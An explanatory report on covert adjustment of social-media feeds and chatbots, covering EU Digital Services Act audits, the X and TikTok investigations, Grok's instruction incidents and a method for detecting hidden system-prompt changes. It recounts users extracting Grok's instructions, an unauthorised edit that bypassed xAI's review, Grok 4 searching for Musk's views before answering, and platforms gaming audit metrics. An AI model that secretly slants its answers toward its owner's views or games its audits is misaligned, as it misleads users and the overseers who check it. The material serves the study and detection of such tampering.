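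A video's view count changes little from one hour to the next. The correlation between hourly records of the same video was 0.98, so 173,050 records held about as much information as 963 independent videos. When the researchers treated every record as a separate observation, the differences in reach therefore appeared far too large to be due to chance. To test the method, they randomly shuffled the political labels among the accounts, which removed any real effect. The hourly analysis still produced a significant difference 95% of the time. An analysis with one value per account did so about 4% of the time, close to the intended 5%.

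When the audit used one value per account, the differences in reach disappeared. In randomly chosen pairs of one pro-Trump and one anti-Trump account, the pro-Trump account had more views per follower about 54% of the time, where 50% would mean equal treatment. For Israel and Palestine, the pro-Israel account had more about 53% of the time. But the margins of error are wide. The true figure for Trump could plausibly lie between 33% and 75%, so the audit rules out only fairly heavy suppression. It had 21 relevant videos about ICE, too few to support any conclusion.

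The audit is weaker still as a test of the new owners. It has no measurements from before the sale, so it can't show whether they changed anything, and it would have missed suppression that ended before April. TikTok's public counters also count views worldwide, while the venture runs only the American service. If the venture cut a video's American audience by half and only a fifth of the views came from the United States, the total would fall by 10%. This matters most for the pro-Palestinian accounts, which posted mainly in Arabic.

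### Who could adjust the feed now

If the venture really controls the retraining and the updates, the Chinese government has lost its most direct way to influence American feeds, since it could have told ByteDance to change a setting. It would now have to hide something in the licensed code without Oracle finding it, or persuade people inside the venture to help.

The new owners face no comparable obstacle. The D.C. Circuit observed that they could keep the same mix of content, and nothing in its reasoning would stop them from secretly changing it. Goldman objected in *DC Circuit Says the TikTok Ban Is Censorship, But Upholds It Anyway* that powerful Americans run covert influence operations too, citing Musk's possible changes to X's algorithm as an example. The law addresses who owns TikTok, so it largely doesn't cover an American owner's hidden preference.

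Oracle's position is the most awkward because it owns part of the venture, has an executive on the board, hosts the algorithm and helps to inspect the code. Its reviewers have good reason to look for Chinese interference but much less reason to report a change that Oracle wanted.

The American government has also gained some influence. The Attorney General receives information from the venture and its security partners and decides whether to enforce the law against the service. The Constitution forbids the government to dictate what a platform promotes, as the D.C. Circuit stressed, but owners who depend on the government's goodwill might agree to an informal request. Outsiders would find such a request as hard to detect as one from Beijing.

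The sale probably made covert adjustment for China less likely, but it had little effect on how hard covert adjustment in general is to detect. Ibrahim and Girmay argue that showing unequal treatment takes either randomised experiments on the platform or much more carefully matched observations. Researchers would need the venture's cooperation to run experiments that vary the ranking itself.

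## The EU Digital Services Act: disclosure, audits and data access

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives some researchers a right to non-public platform data. Researchers who want such data about TikTok's American feed depend on the company's willingness to share it. The Act also requires the largest platforms to describe their recommenders, assess the risks they create and pay for yearly audits. The European Commission enforces the Act against these platforms. The strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and X came under them on 28 August 2023.

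Unlike the Digital Markets Act, which forbids self-preferencing, the Digital Services Act has no general ban on favouritism in ranking. Its value against covert adjustment therefore depends on whether its disclosure and investigation rules would reveal a hidden change. The earlier example of the *Courier*, a newspaper whose scores someone has secretly multiplied by 1.5, is a convenient test of those rules.

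### What users can see

Article 27 requires platforms to set out in plain language, in their terms and conditions, the main parameters of their recommenders. They must name the most significant criteria and give reasons for their relative importance. Verfassungsblog (2023) called this "some progress", because platforms had published few details about how their recommendations work.

The company running the feed in the example could appear to comply by saying that the feed ranks posts by how likely a user is to like or reply to them, and that replies count for more because they start conversations. It would not have to reveal that a reply counts five times as much as a like. The multiplier that boosts one source might qualify as a main parameter, since it moved the *Courier* article from last place to first, and omitting it could then break the law. But users could not tell that anything was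 missing, and the company could argue that a boost for one source among thousands is not one of the feed's most significant criteria.

Under Article 38, a very large platform must also offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. This version can be a chronological feed but doesn't have to be, and a company could apply a secret multiplier to it too.

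If the multiplier affects only the personalised feed, auditors can use the chronological feed as a baseline. Suppose the *Courier* has 10% of the top slots in both feeds, and its share then rises to 14% in the personalised feed only. The newspaper publishing more articles wouldn't explain the rise, because that would have raised its share in both feeds. But readers may have become more interested in its articles, which would also raise its share in the personalised feed alone.

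### Risk assessments

Article 34 requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year and before launching functions likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They must consider effects on elections, public debate and media pluralism, and how the design of their recommender systems contributes to those effects.

The company writes this assessment itself. A manager who ordered the *Courier* boost would be unlikely to mention it, and the staff who write the assessment might not know about it. A change to one setting also may not count as a new function. The assessment would therefore probably not reveal the multiplier. But platforms must keep the supporting documents for at least three years and hand them over on request, so if an employee later leaked the change, investigators could check what the company had written about its ranking at the time.

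X missed the 28 August 2023 deadline for its first assessment report, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision* (2025), which fined the company. The Commission sent X questions about risks to civic discourse and elections on 5 September, and X submitted the report nine days later.

### Yearly audits

Article 37 gives independent auditors white-box access in the broad sense, including all relevant data, the company's premises and answers to their questions. An auditor could quickly find the *Courier*'s name by reading the log of changes to the ranking settings.

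It is less certain that anyone would read that log. The audit tests whether the platform has met its obligations under the Act, many of which don't concern ranking. An auditor checking compliance with Article 27 might compare the public description of the feed with internal documentation, and both could omit the multiplier. Auditors would need to see past settings as well as live ones, because the company could have switched the boost off before they arrived.

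The auditors' opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. They must also describe their methods and, if they could not examine part of the service, explain why. But the public version of their report can omit confidential information, so readers may learn that a recommender passed but not which settings the auditors inspected.

Platforms choose and pay their own auditors, which could compromise the auditors' independence. The Act bars fees that depend on the result, and it bars firms that have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months. No firm may audit the same platform for more than ten consecutive years. These safeguards help, but a firm that hopes for ten years of work still has a reason not to upset its client. The Commission can demand information from the auditors, appoint its own experts and disagree with an audit.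 X cited its independent audit's conclusions in defence of its public database of advertisements, but the Commission still found the database in breach.

### Audits whose measure the platform knows

When auditors announce in advance what they will measure, their work is easier to check, but the platform can then improve its score without changing what the score is supposed to represent. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) examines one way this could happen with measures of harmful content.

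Suppose detection software gives a harmful post a harm score of 0.9 but gives a paraphrase with the same meaning only 0.1. A platform passes the audit if the average score of its recommendations is no higher than 0.2. A platform that recommends only the paraphrase passes with an average of 0.1, even though every post it recommends is harmful.

Burnat and Davidson's remedy is to group versions that mean the same thing and give each the group's highest score. The paraphrase then counts as 0.9, so the platform can pass only if harmful posts make up at most about 22% of its recommendations (0.2 ÷ 0.9). They prove that such a limit holds whichever versions the platform chooses, with an allowance for labelling errors.

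The proof assumes the auditor has listed the versions in advance. It does not cover a platform that invents new kinds of paraphrase or negotiates easier rules with its regulator. Burnat and Davidson tested the method on artificial data, so they do not claim it is ready for audits under the Act.

The idea could also help an auditor look for favouritism. If the auditor announced plans to count posts from the *Courier*'s own account, the platform could instead boost other accounts that repost *Courier* articles. Counting every copy of an article would include those reposts.

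### Researchers' access to data

*Regulating high-reach AI* notes that platforms' terms of service hampered independent research before the Act. Article 40 now gives researchers two kinds of access to platform data if they are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and can protect the data.

The first type of access covers data that anyone can see on the platform, such as public posts and view counts, and is open to non-profit groups as well as universities. Complete public data would help researchers look for a structural break, as Graham and Andrejevic did with Musk's posts, but it would not show what caused it.

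The second kind covers non-public data and requires more vetting. Researchers affiliated with a research organisation apply to the national regulator in the EU country where the platform is based, or through the regulator in their own country. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, either because it doesn't have the data or because access would seriously endanger its security or confidential information such as trade secrets. If it does, it must propose another way to meet the researchers' needs, and the regulator has 15 days to decide.

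In July 2025 the Commission adopted a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, that added detailed rules on data access. It took effect that October. Researchers apply through a central portal, and platforms must publish an overview of the data that researchers can request. The act's examples of such data include data used to personalise recommendations and the results of tests on new features.

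Researchers could use this route to expose the multiplier if they obtained each post's score before and after the final adjustments. If those adjustments raised the scores of all the *Courier*'s posts by exactly half and no other source's, readers' interest could not explain the increase. However, the researchers would have to know which scores to ask for and show that they needed them to study a systemic risk, such as a threat to elections. The company would also have to have stored the scores. Researchers would still rely on the company to tell them about temporary changes, and this reliance is how Meta's break-glass measures complicated research on the 2020 election.

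#### Trade secrets and gaming

A ranking system is commercially valuable, and competitors could learn from its details. Ehlen, Riede and McHugh, lawyers at Freshfields, argue that the Act's aims require continually balancing transparency, privacy and commercial interests. They expect data requests to cause further difficulties for platforms and regulators.

The amendment procedure partly addresses this concern because a platform can offer a less revealing form of access, such as scores for a sample of posts instead of the model that produced them. Platforms can seek amendments on trade secret grounds only for researchers' requests. Regulators must take account of confidentiality when they use a company's data, but the Act gives platforms no right to have a regulator's own request amended.

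Platforms also warn that spammers could exploit detailed ranking criteria. The Act largely avoids this risk by requiring platforms to publish only the main parameters and reserving the details for regulators, auditors and vetted researchers. X's decision to publish its working weights in August 2026 suggests that the risk is manageable for at least some details.

### What the Commission can demand

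The Commission has the best chance of finding a hidden multiplier in a platform's recommender. It can require the platform to explain the recommender's design, logic, functioning and testing, and it can order access to databases and algorithms. Its inspectors can enter offices, copy records and question staff. The Commission can use these powers before it opens formal proceedings, and it can order a company to preserve documents.

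A request for every change to the ranking settings over the past year, and who approved each one, could reveal both the *Courier* boost and who wanted it. An outside audit would be unlikely to reveal who wanted it. The company might still answer incompletely or have no record of a spoken instruction. The Commission can fine the company for a misleading answer, but only if it discovers that the answer was misleading.

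### The investigation of X's recommender

On 17 January 2025 the Commission used several of these powers in its investigation of X, which it had opened in December 2023. EU Reporter's *Commission addresses additional investigatory measures to X in the ongoing proceedings* lists the steps. X had until 15 February to provide internal documents about its recommender and any recent changes to it. X also had to preserve documents about future changes until the end of 2025, unless the investigation ended sooner. The Commission also asked for access to technical interfaces that would let it study content moderation and how accounts go viral.

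The Commission's investigation of X concerns hidden political tuning more directly than any other under the Act. The Reuters report *EU steps up probe into Musk's X, days ahead of Trump inauguration* said the Commission was assessing whether X's algorithms boosted a single narrative and "shadow-banned" other views by quietly making them less visible. The Commission said Musk was free to express his opinions and hold live streams with politicians. Musk called the criticism an affront to democracy and free speech.

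The order to preserve documents covered changes made from January 2025 onwards, so it did not cover the alleged boost to Musk's posts in July 2024. The request for documents would have covered records from that period only if a change made six months earlier counted as "recent".

The public doesn't know what X handed over. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the European Parliament that findings of ongoing investigations stay confidential (Virkkunen, *Parliamentary question*, 2025). In January 2026 the Commission widened the case to include X's switch to a recommender that uses Grok (SCL, *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems*, 2026). It opened a separate investigation into Grok on the same day, mainly over sexual images. By early November, officials had apparently not accused X of breaking the law through its recommender,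 since they described their new findings against TikTok as the first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommendations.

### The €120 million fine

The fine that X received on 5 December 2025, the first under the Act, had three other grounds:

- X's blue checkmark misled users, because the public associated it with verified identity and X had changed what it meant.
- X's database of advertisements was not properly searchable or reliable, and outside programs could not query it as the law requires.
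- X obstructed researchers' access to public data.

None of these is a finding of hidden political tuning. The Commission discusses algorithmic amplification in its decision as part of its case about what users took the checkmark to mean. The advertising database is relevant to covert influence because it should show who paid for an advertisement and which groups the advertiser targeted, but it doesn't show how X ranks ordinary posts.

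On the third ground, which bears on detection, the European Commission objected that X interpreted the eligibility rules too narrowly, set data limits too low and prohibited researchers from collecting public data independently. X answered that it had legitimate reasons to forbid indiscriminate scraping (the automated copying of pages), and that researchers could have requested access by email before it set up a formal process. A platform has to protect its users' data and its servers, but it can do that without excluding researchers who meet the Act's conditions.

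eucrim's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* reports that X had 60 working days to propose changes to the checkmark and 90 to submit an action plan on the other two breaches. The Commission accepted the plan on 16 July 2026. X promised a better advertising database and faster screening of researchers, who would get public data for free. It also agreed to stop prohibiting eligible researchers from scraping and to commission an outside audit of the changes. X has six months to make the changes.

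The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) records that the board of national regulators judged the audit measures in X's plan, and therefore the whole plan, insufficient. The Commission accepted the plan anyway, but clarified several points that X has to consider. The plan does not cover the weights in X's feed.

### X's court challenge and the free speech objection

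*X challenges €120m Digital Services Act fine at EU court* (Brandstätter and Crofts, 2026) reports that Musk, X.AI Holdings and two X companies challenged the fine in three cases, which the EU's General Court registered on 16 February 2026. The Commission had addressed its decision to Musk personally as well as to the companies. In a statement reproduced by Bitdefender, X complained of a superficial investigation, serious procedural errors and "prosecutorial bias".

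The US Justice Department announced on 24 September that it had applied to support X's side. It accused the Commission of extending its authority to American companies outside its jurisdiction. The Commission replied that it had a solid case and a sovereign right to protect its citizens through legislation (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). The dispute concerns the fine, so its outcome would not establish whether X's recommender is fair or rigged.

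ADF International (2026), an advocacy group that supports X's case, calls the Act a censorship law. This objection to the fine is weak, because none of the fine's three grounds restricts what people may post. The objection is stronger against the investigation of X's recommender. To decide that an algorithm boosts a narrative, officials need some idea of how prominent it should be, and many people would not trust a public authority to judge that. Investigators can reduce the problem by looking for undisclosed rules that favour particular accounts or parties. For example, they could identify the *Courier* multiplier without deciding how many readers the newspaper should have.

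The Act also lets public authorities influence ranking. Very large platforms must reduce the risks they identify, and the law suggests adapting their recommenders as one way to do this. In a crisis that seriously threatens public security or health, the Commission can require platforms to take action for up to three months. It has to publish that decision, which makes it harder to give a secret political order. But the platform chooses the specific measures, and users may never learn which posts were ranked lower. If a platform changed its ranking after an informal conversation with officials, there might be no public decision.

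### The findings on TikTok's feed

The Commission also opened an investigation into TikTok over election integrity in December 2024, which includes an analysis of the company's algorithms, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments on the DSA*. The preliminary findings the Commission announced on 6 November 2026 concern a different problem. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes "rabbit holes", in which users who watch videos about subjects such as sadness or body image receive more and more of them.

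Officials accuse TikTok of failing to properly assess and reduce this risk. They say its attempts to diversify the feed are ineffective and that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while. TikTok rejects the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026). The findings are preliminary, and TikTok can contest the evidence before the Commission decides whether to fine it up to 6% of its annual global revenue.

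The free speech objection is stronger here than in the X checkmark case. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that the investigators deliberately chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. Officials answer that they want TikTok to rely more on what users say they want and less on signals such as watch time, not to remove any of the videos. This still restricts how a company may recommend lawful speech, but it does not favour one political view over another.

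The Commission obtained internal documents and data and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. It kept its exact test methods secret so that platforms could not game them. This secrecy avoids the problem that Burnat and Davidson describe, but it also prevents independent researchers from checking the tests, although TikTok has a right to examine the evidence against it.

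Martin also recounts a Bloomberg report about an internal TikTok review, which described a control group of about 10% of users from whom the company withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Companies need control groups to learn whether a safety measure works, but an auditor whose test account was in this group could have mistaken the effects of withholding those changes for ordinary personalisation.

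One official said the investigators had not needed the exact algorithm. They were asking whether the feed kept serving potentially harmful videos and whether TikTok had done enough about it, which they could judge from the feed's behaviour and the company's documents. In a case like the *Courier*'s, investigators would also need the settings, or a record of who changed them.

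## Grok's changing instructions and how outsiders measured them

Grok is a chatbot made by Musk's company xAI. People can use it through its app or website, or tag it in a post on X to get a public reply. Between February and July 2025, four controversies arose over what xAI had set it up to say. Users learned about Grok's instructions mostly by asking the chatbot to print them or by reading the copies that xAI later published, whereas the European Commission needed legal powers to find out how X ranks posts. Journalists and researchers then tried to measure how much the instructions changed Grok's answers.

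### The February instruction

xAI released Grok 3 on 17 February 2025. Within days, a user asked it who spread the most disinformation on X and told it to print the instructions it followed when choosing sources. According to eWeek, the list included an order to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". VentureBeat traced screenshots of the instruction to an X user known as Wyatt Walls, who writes about AI and law.

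A chatbot's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, because a model can make up plausible text, but in this case xAI confirmed it. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had changed the prompt without asking anyone for confirmation, believing it would help. Fortune (2025) reports that he also said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". According to The Decoder (2025), he called the change "obviously not in line with our values" and said that xAI had reversed it once users pointed it out. The reversal had happened by 23 February, so the instruction was in Grok 3 for at most six days.

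The instruction was a covert adjustment even if only one employee wanted it. It protected xAI's owner and the president he had campaigned for, though no public evidence shows that either man asked for it. Babuschkin also defended xAI's openness in a post he later deleted, writing that the company deliberately left its prompts unprotected so that users could see what it asked Grok to do (quoted on Willison's blog about software and AI, 2026). This openness did let users catch the instruction quickly.

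It remained unclear whether Grok had gone back to normal. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes tests from April in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said that the prompt had not changed. The article suggests that further training or a hidden adjustment to the output may have caused the difference. An ordinary model update or different search results could also explain it. When someone asked xAI to be more open about these other ways of steering Grok, Babuschkin replied "Good point".

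### The change of 14 May

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone edited the prompt of the Grok account that replies to posts on X. For a few hours, Grok brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that a baseball podcast asked Grok for a player's statistics. Grok supplied them and then wrote at length about attacks on white farmers. Other users got similar replies to questions about a wrestling match and the name of HBO's streaming service.

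New York Times reporter Aric Toler first documented the pattern, and CNBC reproduced it. Asking Grok for the cause worked less well than in February because its answers conflicted. It told several users that it had instructions to treat the genocide as real, but told CNBC that nobody had programmed it to promote the idea.

xAI published its explanation on 16 May. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the edit had got around the company's review process and, in xAI's words, directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic". The company did not say who had made it or what had happened to them. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change. It also promised extra checks on employees' edits and a team that would watch for bad answers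 around the clock.

Kröger and Barkett (2025) point out in *Don't Change My View* that xAI never released the altered prompt. Nobody outside the company can therefore compare its wording with xAI's description. It is also unclear whether the edit affected other answers. On 15 May, Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust, and four days later xAI had not said whether the same change was responsible.

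People noticed the edit so quickly because it was clumsy. A loosely worded instruction about South Africa in the system prompt can affect even a reply about baseball. If the instruction had applied only when users asked about South Africa, far fewer people would have seen its effects, and those who did would have had less reason to find the answers strange.

### July and the "politically incorrect" lines

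In June 2025 Grok told a user that right-wing political violence in America had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* notes that Grok's original answer was correct.

On Friday 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. Over the weekend, the company added instructions to Grok's prompt to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if it could substantiate them well. These instructions appeared in the public repository, and *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported the complaints they provoked. The instruction about the media ended by saying that Grok need not repeat this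 to the user, so people who read only Grok's answers might not have known about the assumption.

On Tuesday 8 July, Grok called itself "MechaHitler", attacked a person over a Jewish surname and named Adolf Hitler as the right man to deal with "anti-white hate". xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line that day, about two days after adding it, and Grok stopped posting text replies on X that afternoon. The company said it was deleting the posts and had taken steps to block hate speech before Grok could post it.

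Willison first guessed that the two published instructions had caused the outburst. In a post-mortem on 12 July, however, xAI blamed different lines, including one that told Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison found that this sentence appeared nowhere in the history of the published prompts, although xAI had promised two months earlier to publish its prompts. xAI was updating the repository by hand, and Willison urged it to make each new prompt appear there automatically.

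The software developer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, doubted that a prompt alone could explain Grok's behavior, because a small edit could not make other companies' models praise Hitler. If he is right, something in Grok's training had made it unusually easy to influence, and outsiders could not learn what it was from the repository or the post-mortem.

### Grok 4 and its owner's opinions

xAI released Grok 4 on the night of 9 July, while the previous incident was still in the news. By the next day, users had noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's views before it answered a controversial question. Grok 4 displayed a summary of its reasoning and its searches, so they could watch this happen.

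Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced the behaviour on the first attempt by asking the chatbot which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine and requesting a one-word answer. It searched X for Musk's posts containing "Israel", "Palestine", "Gaza" or "Hamas", then answered "Israel". For another user, Grok looked for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, rather than whom Grok supported, it ran several searches and wrote a long comparison of both sides. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that users saw similar searches for questions about abortion and immigration, but not for a question about the best type of mango.

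No published prompt told Grok 4 to do this. Willison also got the chatbot to print its system prompt and the description of its search tool, and neither mentioned Musk. The prompt instructed Grok to find sources that represented all sides of a controversy. It allowed Grok to reveal its instructions to anyone who asked, which makes it less likely that xAI was hiding another instruction.

Willison's best guess was that Grok used Musk's opinions as a guide to its own because it had information that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI. He thought there was a good chance this was unintended. xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July, saying that when Grok was asked what it thought, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company.

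That explanation is plausible, and if it is right, the behaviour was an accident of training rather than a covert adjustment. But the public evidence can't rule out that someone deliberately trained a secret loyalty into Grok. Reading the prompt more carefully would not settle the question, because an accidental preference and a planted one would both be in the model's weights.

xAI's quick remedy was to add a line to the prompt that told Grok to rely on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. That line came less than six days after the release. A comment in an earlier revision had said that deferring to Musk was not the desired policy and that a fix to the underlying model was on the way. The new line did appear in the repository, so outsiders could at least see how xAI was trying to suppress the habit. They had no comparable way to check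 the fix to the model.

### What xAI publishes now

For a while, xAI was one of the more open companies about its chatbot's instructions. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (November 2025) compared developers and found that only xAI and Anthropic published their chatbots' system prompts. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and three Chinese developers did not. Anthropic's published prompts left out the descriptions of the tools its models could use and did not cover API access. xAI's repository was broader in one respect, because it included the text xAI inserted into API requests.

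In September 2026, the GitHub page of xAI, which now calls itself SpaceXAI there, showed that the company had updated the code for X's feed that month but had not updated its repository of Grok's prompts since 18 November 2025. The company has also released newer models, such as Grok 4.3. These models may use the same instructions that xAI published in 2025, but the public copies seem much more likely to be out of date, given that xAI revised the prompt several times in a single week of July 2025.

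xAI does still publish some instructions. In July 2026 it released the code of Grok Build, its coding tool, including the main prompt, after users discovered that the tool could upload entire folders to the company's servers. Willison notes that the code arrived in a single batch, so it gave no history of earlier versions.

### Grokipedia and the election test of 2026

The clearest undisclosed change that outsiders have reported in 2026 concerns Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that xAI's model writes and maintains. DiResta and Robertson (2026) report in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* that the site stopped processing proposed edits without announcing it. The cause could have been a fault rather than a decision, so this is more an example of missing disclosure than of political tuning.

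Grokipedia has a measurable political slant that differs by the politician's party. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Posztos, 2026) compared the biographies of 1,614 American politicians on Grokipedia and Wikipedia in February and November 2026. For nine in ten Republicans, but only about half of Democrats, the Grokipedia article read as if it had a more conservative author than the Wikipedia article.

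Posztos found that politicians' own ideology explained Grokipedia's apparent bias towards Republicans. Among the 1,022 with voting records in Congress, more conservative politicians had biographies that seemed to be written by more conservative authors, and this relationship was about twice as steep on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. The most liberal politicians' biographies were further left on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia. Posztos also checked for extra bias in the biographies of Republicans in races where Musk's campaign group had spent money, and found none.

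A more direct test of the model itself gave a more partisan result. On 21 October 2026, the research group Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol, through the xAI and OpenAI APIs, whom to vote for in 479 American elections. It asked each question three times, let the models search the web and told them not to avoid choosing. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) reports that when the models picked a candidate from one of the two main parties, Grok chose the Republican in 952 of 1,038 answers (92%) and GPT chose the Democrat in 1,082 of 1,111 (97%). Each model also refused to answer in more than 300 cases.

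These figures measure a lean on one day and don't show that either company had changed anything. The lean may also depend heavily on what the models found in their web searches. In a follow-up test that removed web search and listed the candidates' names and parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races. Both companies' consumer apps also refused to answer the original question, and OpenAI objected that the API test did not represent people's experience in ChatGPT.

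### Replaying old prompts

To show that an instruction caused a shift, a tester has to vary only that instruction. The New York Times did this for Grok. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes how reporters used Grok's API to ask it 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago. Before each round, they inserted one of the system prompts that xAI had used at different times. This let them recreate earlier behaviour without having collected answers at the time.

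One question was whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. With the 16 May prompt, Grok declined to answer without neutral statistics, but with the 6 July prompt it said the left had been associated with more violent incidents. Between those dates, Musk had promised a fix on this subject.

By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, particularly on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a passage of the Times article that FlowingData quotes.

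The count alone is weaker evidence of a rightward push than it may seem. If each answer were equally likely to move right or left, a split at least as uneven as 21 right and 14 left would occur about 31% of the time. The count also ignores how far each answer moved. The division by subject is more informative, because random variation would be unlikely to move economic answers one way and social answers the other.

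The reporters also tested a business version of Grok that ran without xAI's editorial instructions. Its answers to the same questions were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This comparison is the strongest part of the test because it suggests that the prompt, rather than the underlying model, was the main source of the slant. Together with the dates of the edits and Musk's public complaints, it is good evidence that the slant was intentional.

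This is a less clear case of covert adjustment because xAI published the lines about media bias and political incorrectness as it introduced them. Anyone could have read them, though probably few of Grok's users did. Reporters could replay only the prompts they had, so their test could not measure the effect of any line missing from the repository. An auditor also could not repeat the test on Grok's current instructions if xAI no longer publishes them.

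### Detecting a change without the prompt

Kröger and Barkett tested a method for that harder situation, in which the auditor sees only the answers. They adapted a technique that other researchers had developed to tell whether a company was using someone else's system prompt without permission. It works as follows:

1. The auditor picks a sensitive topic and writes a fixed set of open questions about it. Kröger and Barkett used GPT-4o to write five for each experiment.
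2. The auditor puts each question to the chatbot several times and stores the answers. At a later date, the auditor asks the same questions the same number of times.
3. A second model converts each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Answers with similar meanings get similar vectors.
4. The auditor averages the vectors from each date and calculates the cosine similarity of the two averages, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and lower if they diverge.
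5. A permutation test then determines whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. For each question, a program mixes the old and new answers, deals them into two random groups and recalculates the similarity. It repeats this many times. If fewer than 5% of the random groupings are as dissimilar as the real ones, the auditor concludes that the chatbot has changed.

Suppose, for simplicity, that each vector has just two numbers, and that an auditor asks one question four times on each date. The average vector is (0.9, 0.3) on the first date and (0.6, 0.7) on the second. Their cosine similarity is

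(0.9 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7) ÷ (√(0.9² + 0.3²) × √(0.6² + 0.7²)) ≈ 0.86

Whether 0.86 is low depends on how much the answers vary even when the instructions stay the same. There are 70 ways to split eight answers into two groups of four. If the real grouping gives the lowest similarity, only its mirror image, with the dates swapped, matches it. The probability of such a result by chance is 2 ÷ 70, or about 2.9%, which is below the 5% threshold. With only three answers per date, the probability could never be lower than 2 ÷ 20, or 10%, so the auditor could not detect a change, however large, with a single question.

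#### Results in three scenarios

Kröger and Barkett simulated covert changes by editing system prompts. In the first scenario, they added a religious belief to a short neutral prompt, for example by telling the model that it was a Christian who believed in the Bible. In the second, they told the model that it believed a particular conspiracy theory, and that this belief should influence its answers without being mentioned. The questions covered politics in general, and none were about the theory. In the third, they gave a conservative Christian slant to the long prompt that xAI had published for Grok 4. They left some prompts unchanged in each scenario to see how often the test raised a false alarm.

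| Scenario | Model | Changes detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious belief | GPT-4o mini | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religious belief | GPT-4o | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religious belief | Claude Sonnet 4 | 76 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Conspiracy theory | GPT-4o mini | 62 of 62 | 0 of 38 |
| Conspiracy theory | GPT-4o | 62 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| Conspiracy theory | Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
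| Altered Grok 4 prompt | Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

Overall, the test caught about 98% of the changes. The conspiracy results are the most encouraging, because an auditor usually won't know which subject a company has tampered with. All 37 Grok detections concern the same altered prompt, so they show that the test reliably catches that edit, but not that it would catch most edits to a long prompt.

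A detected change may also be harmless. The technique is so sensitive that even spelling mistakes in a system prompt can trigger it, and it detects only that the answers differ, not in which direction. Kröger and Barkett suggest following up by comparing the answers with the positions of political parties, but they suspect that existing methods cost too much to run often and could miss subtle changes in framing.

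The real incidents suggest other gaps. General political questions might not have exposed the February instruction, which applied to sources linking two men to misinformation. Grok 4 was searching for Musk's opinions by the day after its release, so an auditor who started with that model would have recorded these searches as normal behaviour.

#### False alarms

False alarms become a bigger problem when an auditor tests many topics every day. Testing 100 topics at the 5% significance level produces about five false alarms a day by chance, or about 150 in a 30-day month. If the company changes its chatbot's treatment of one topic that month, the auditor has to pick out the one genuine alarm from about 150 false ones. Kröger and Barkett acknowledge the problem but leave it to the existing statistical literature, since their experiments compared only two dates.

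The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of topics. At 0.05%, the 100 daily tests would produce a false alarm once every 20 days on average. But the auditor would miss more subtle changes unless they collected more answers. The program would also need several thousand random groupings per topic to estimate such small probabilities.

The auditor could also wait for a second alarm on the same topic the next day. If the two tests are independent, chance will produce a double alarm for a given topic 0.25% of the time, or about one every four days across 100 topics. This works only if the auditor compares the second day's answers with a new set of baseline answers, because an unusual baseline could cause false alarms on both days. The auditor would also miss any change as brief as the May incident.

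### Telling a new prompt from a new model

When a chatbot's answers shift, the auditor still has to work out which component changed. The company may even have replaced the model. In October 2026 Musk said that one xAI product, Grok Bot, would use Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and other companies' models, depending on what was likely to give the best result (Constantin, 2026, *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*). Two users of the same product could therefore get politically different answers because different companies' models wrote them.

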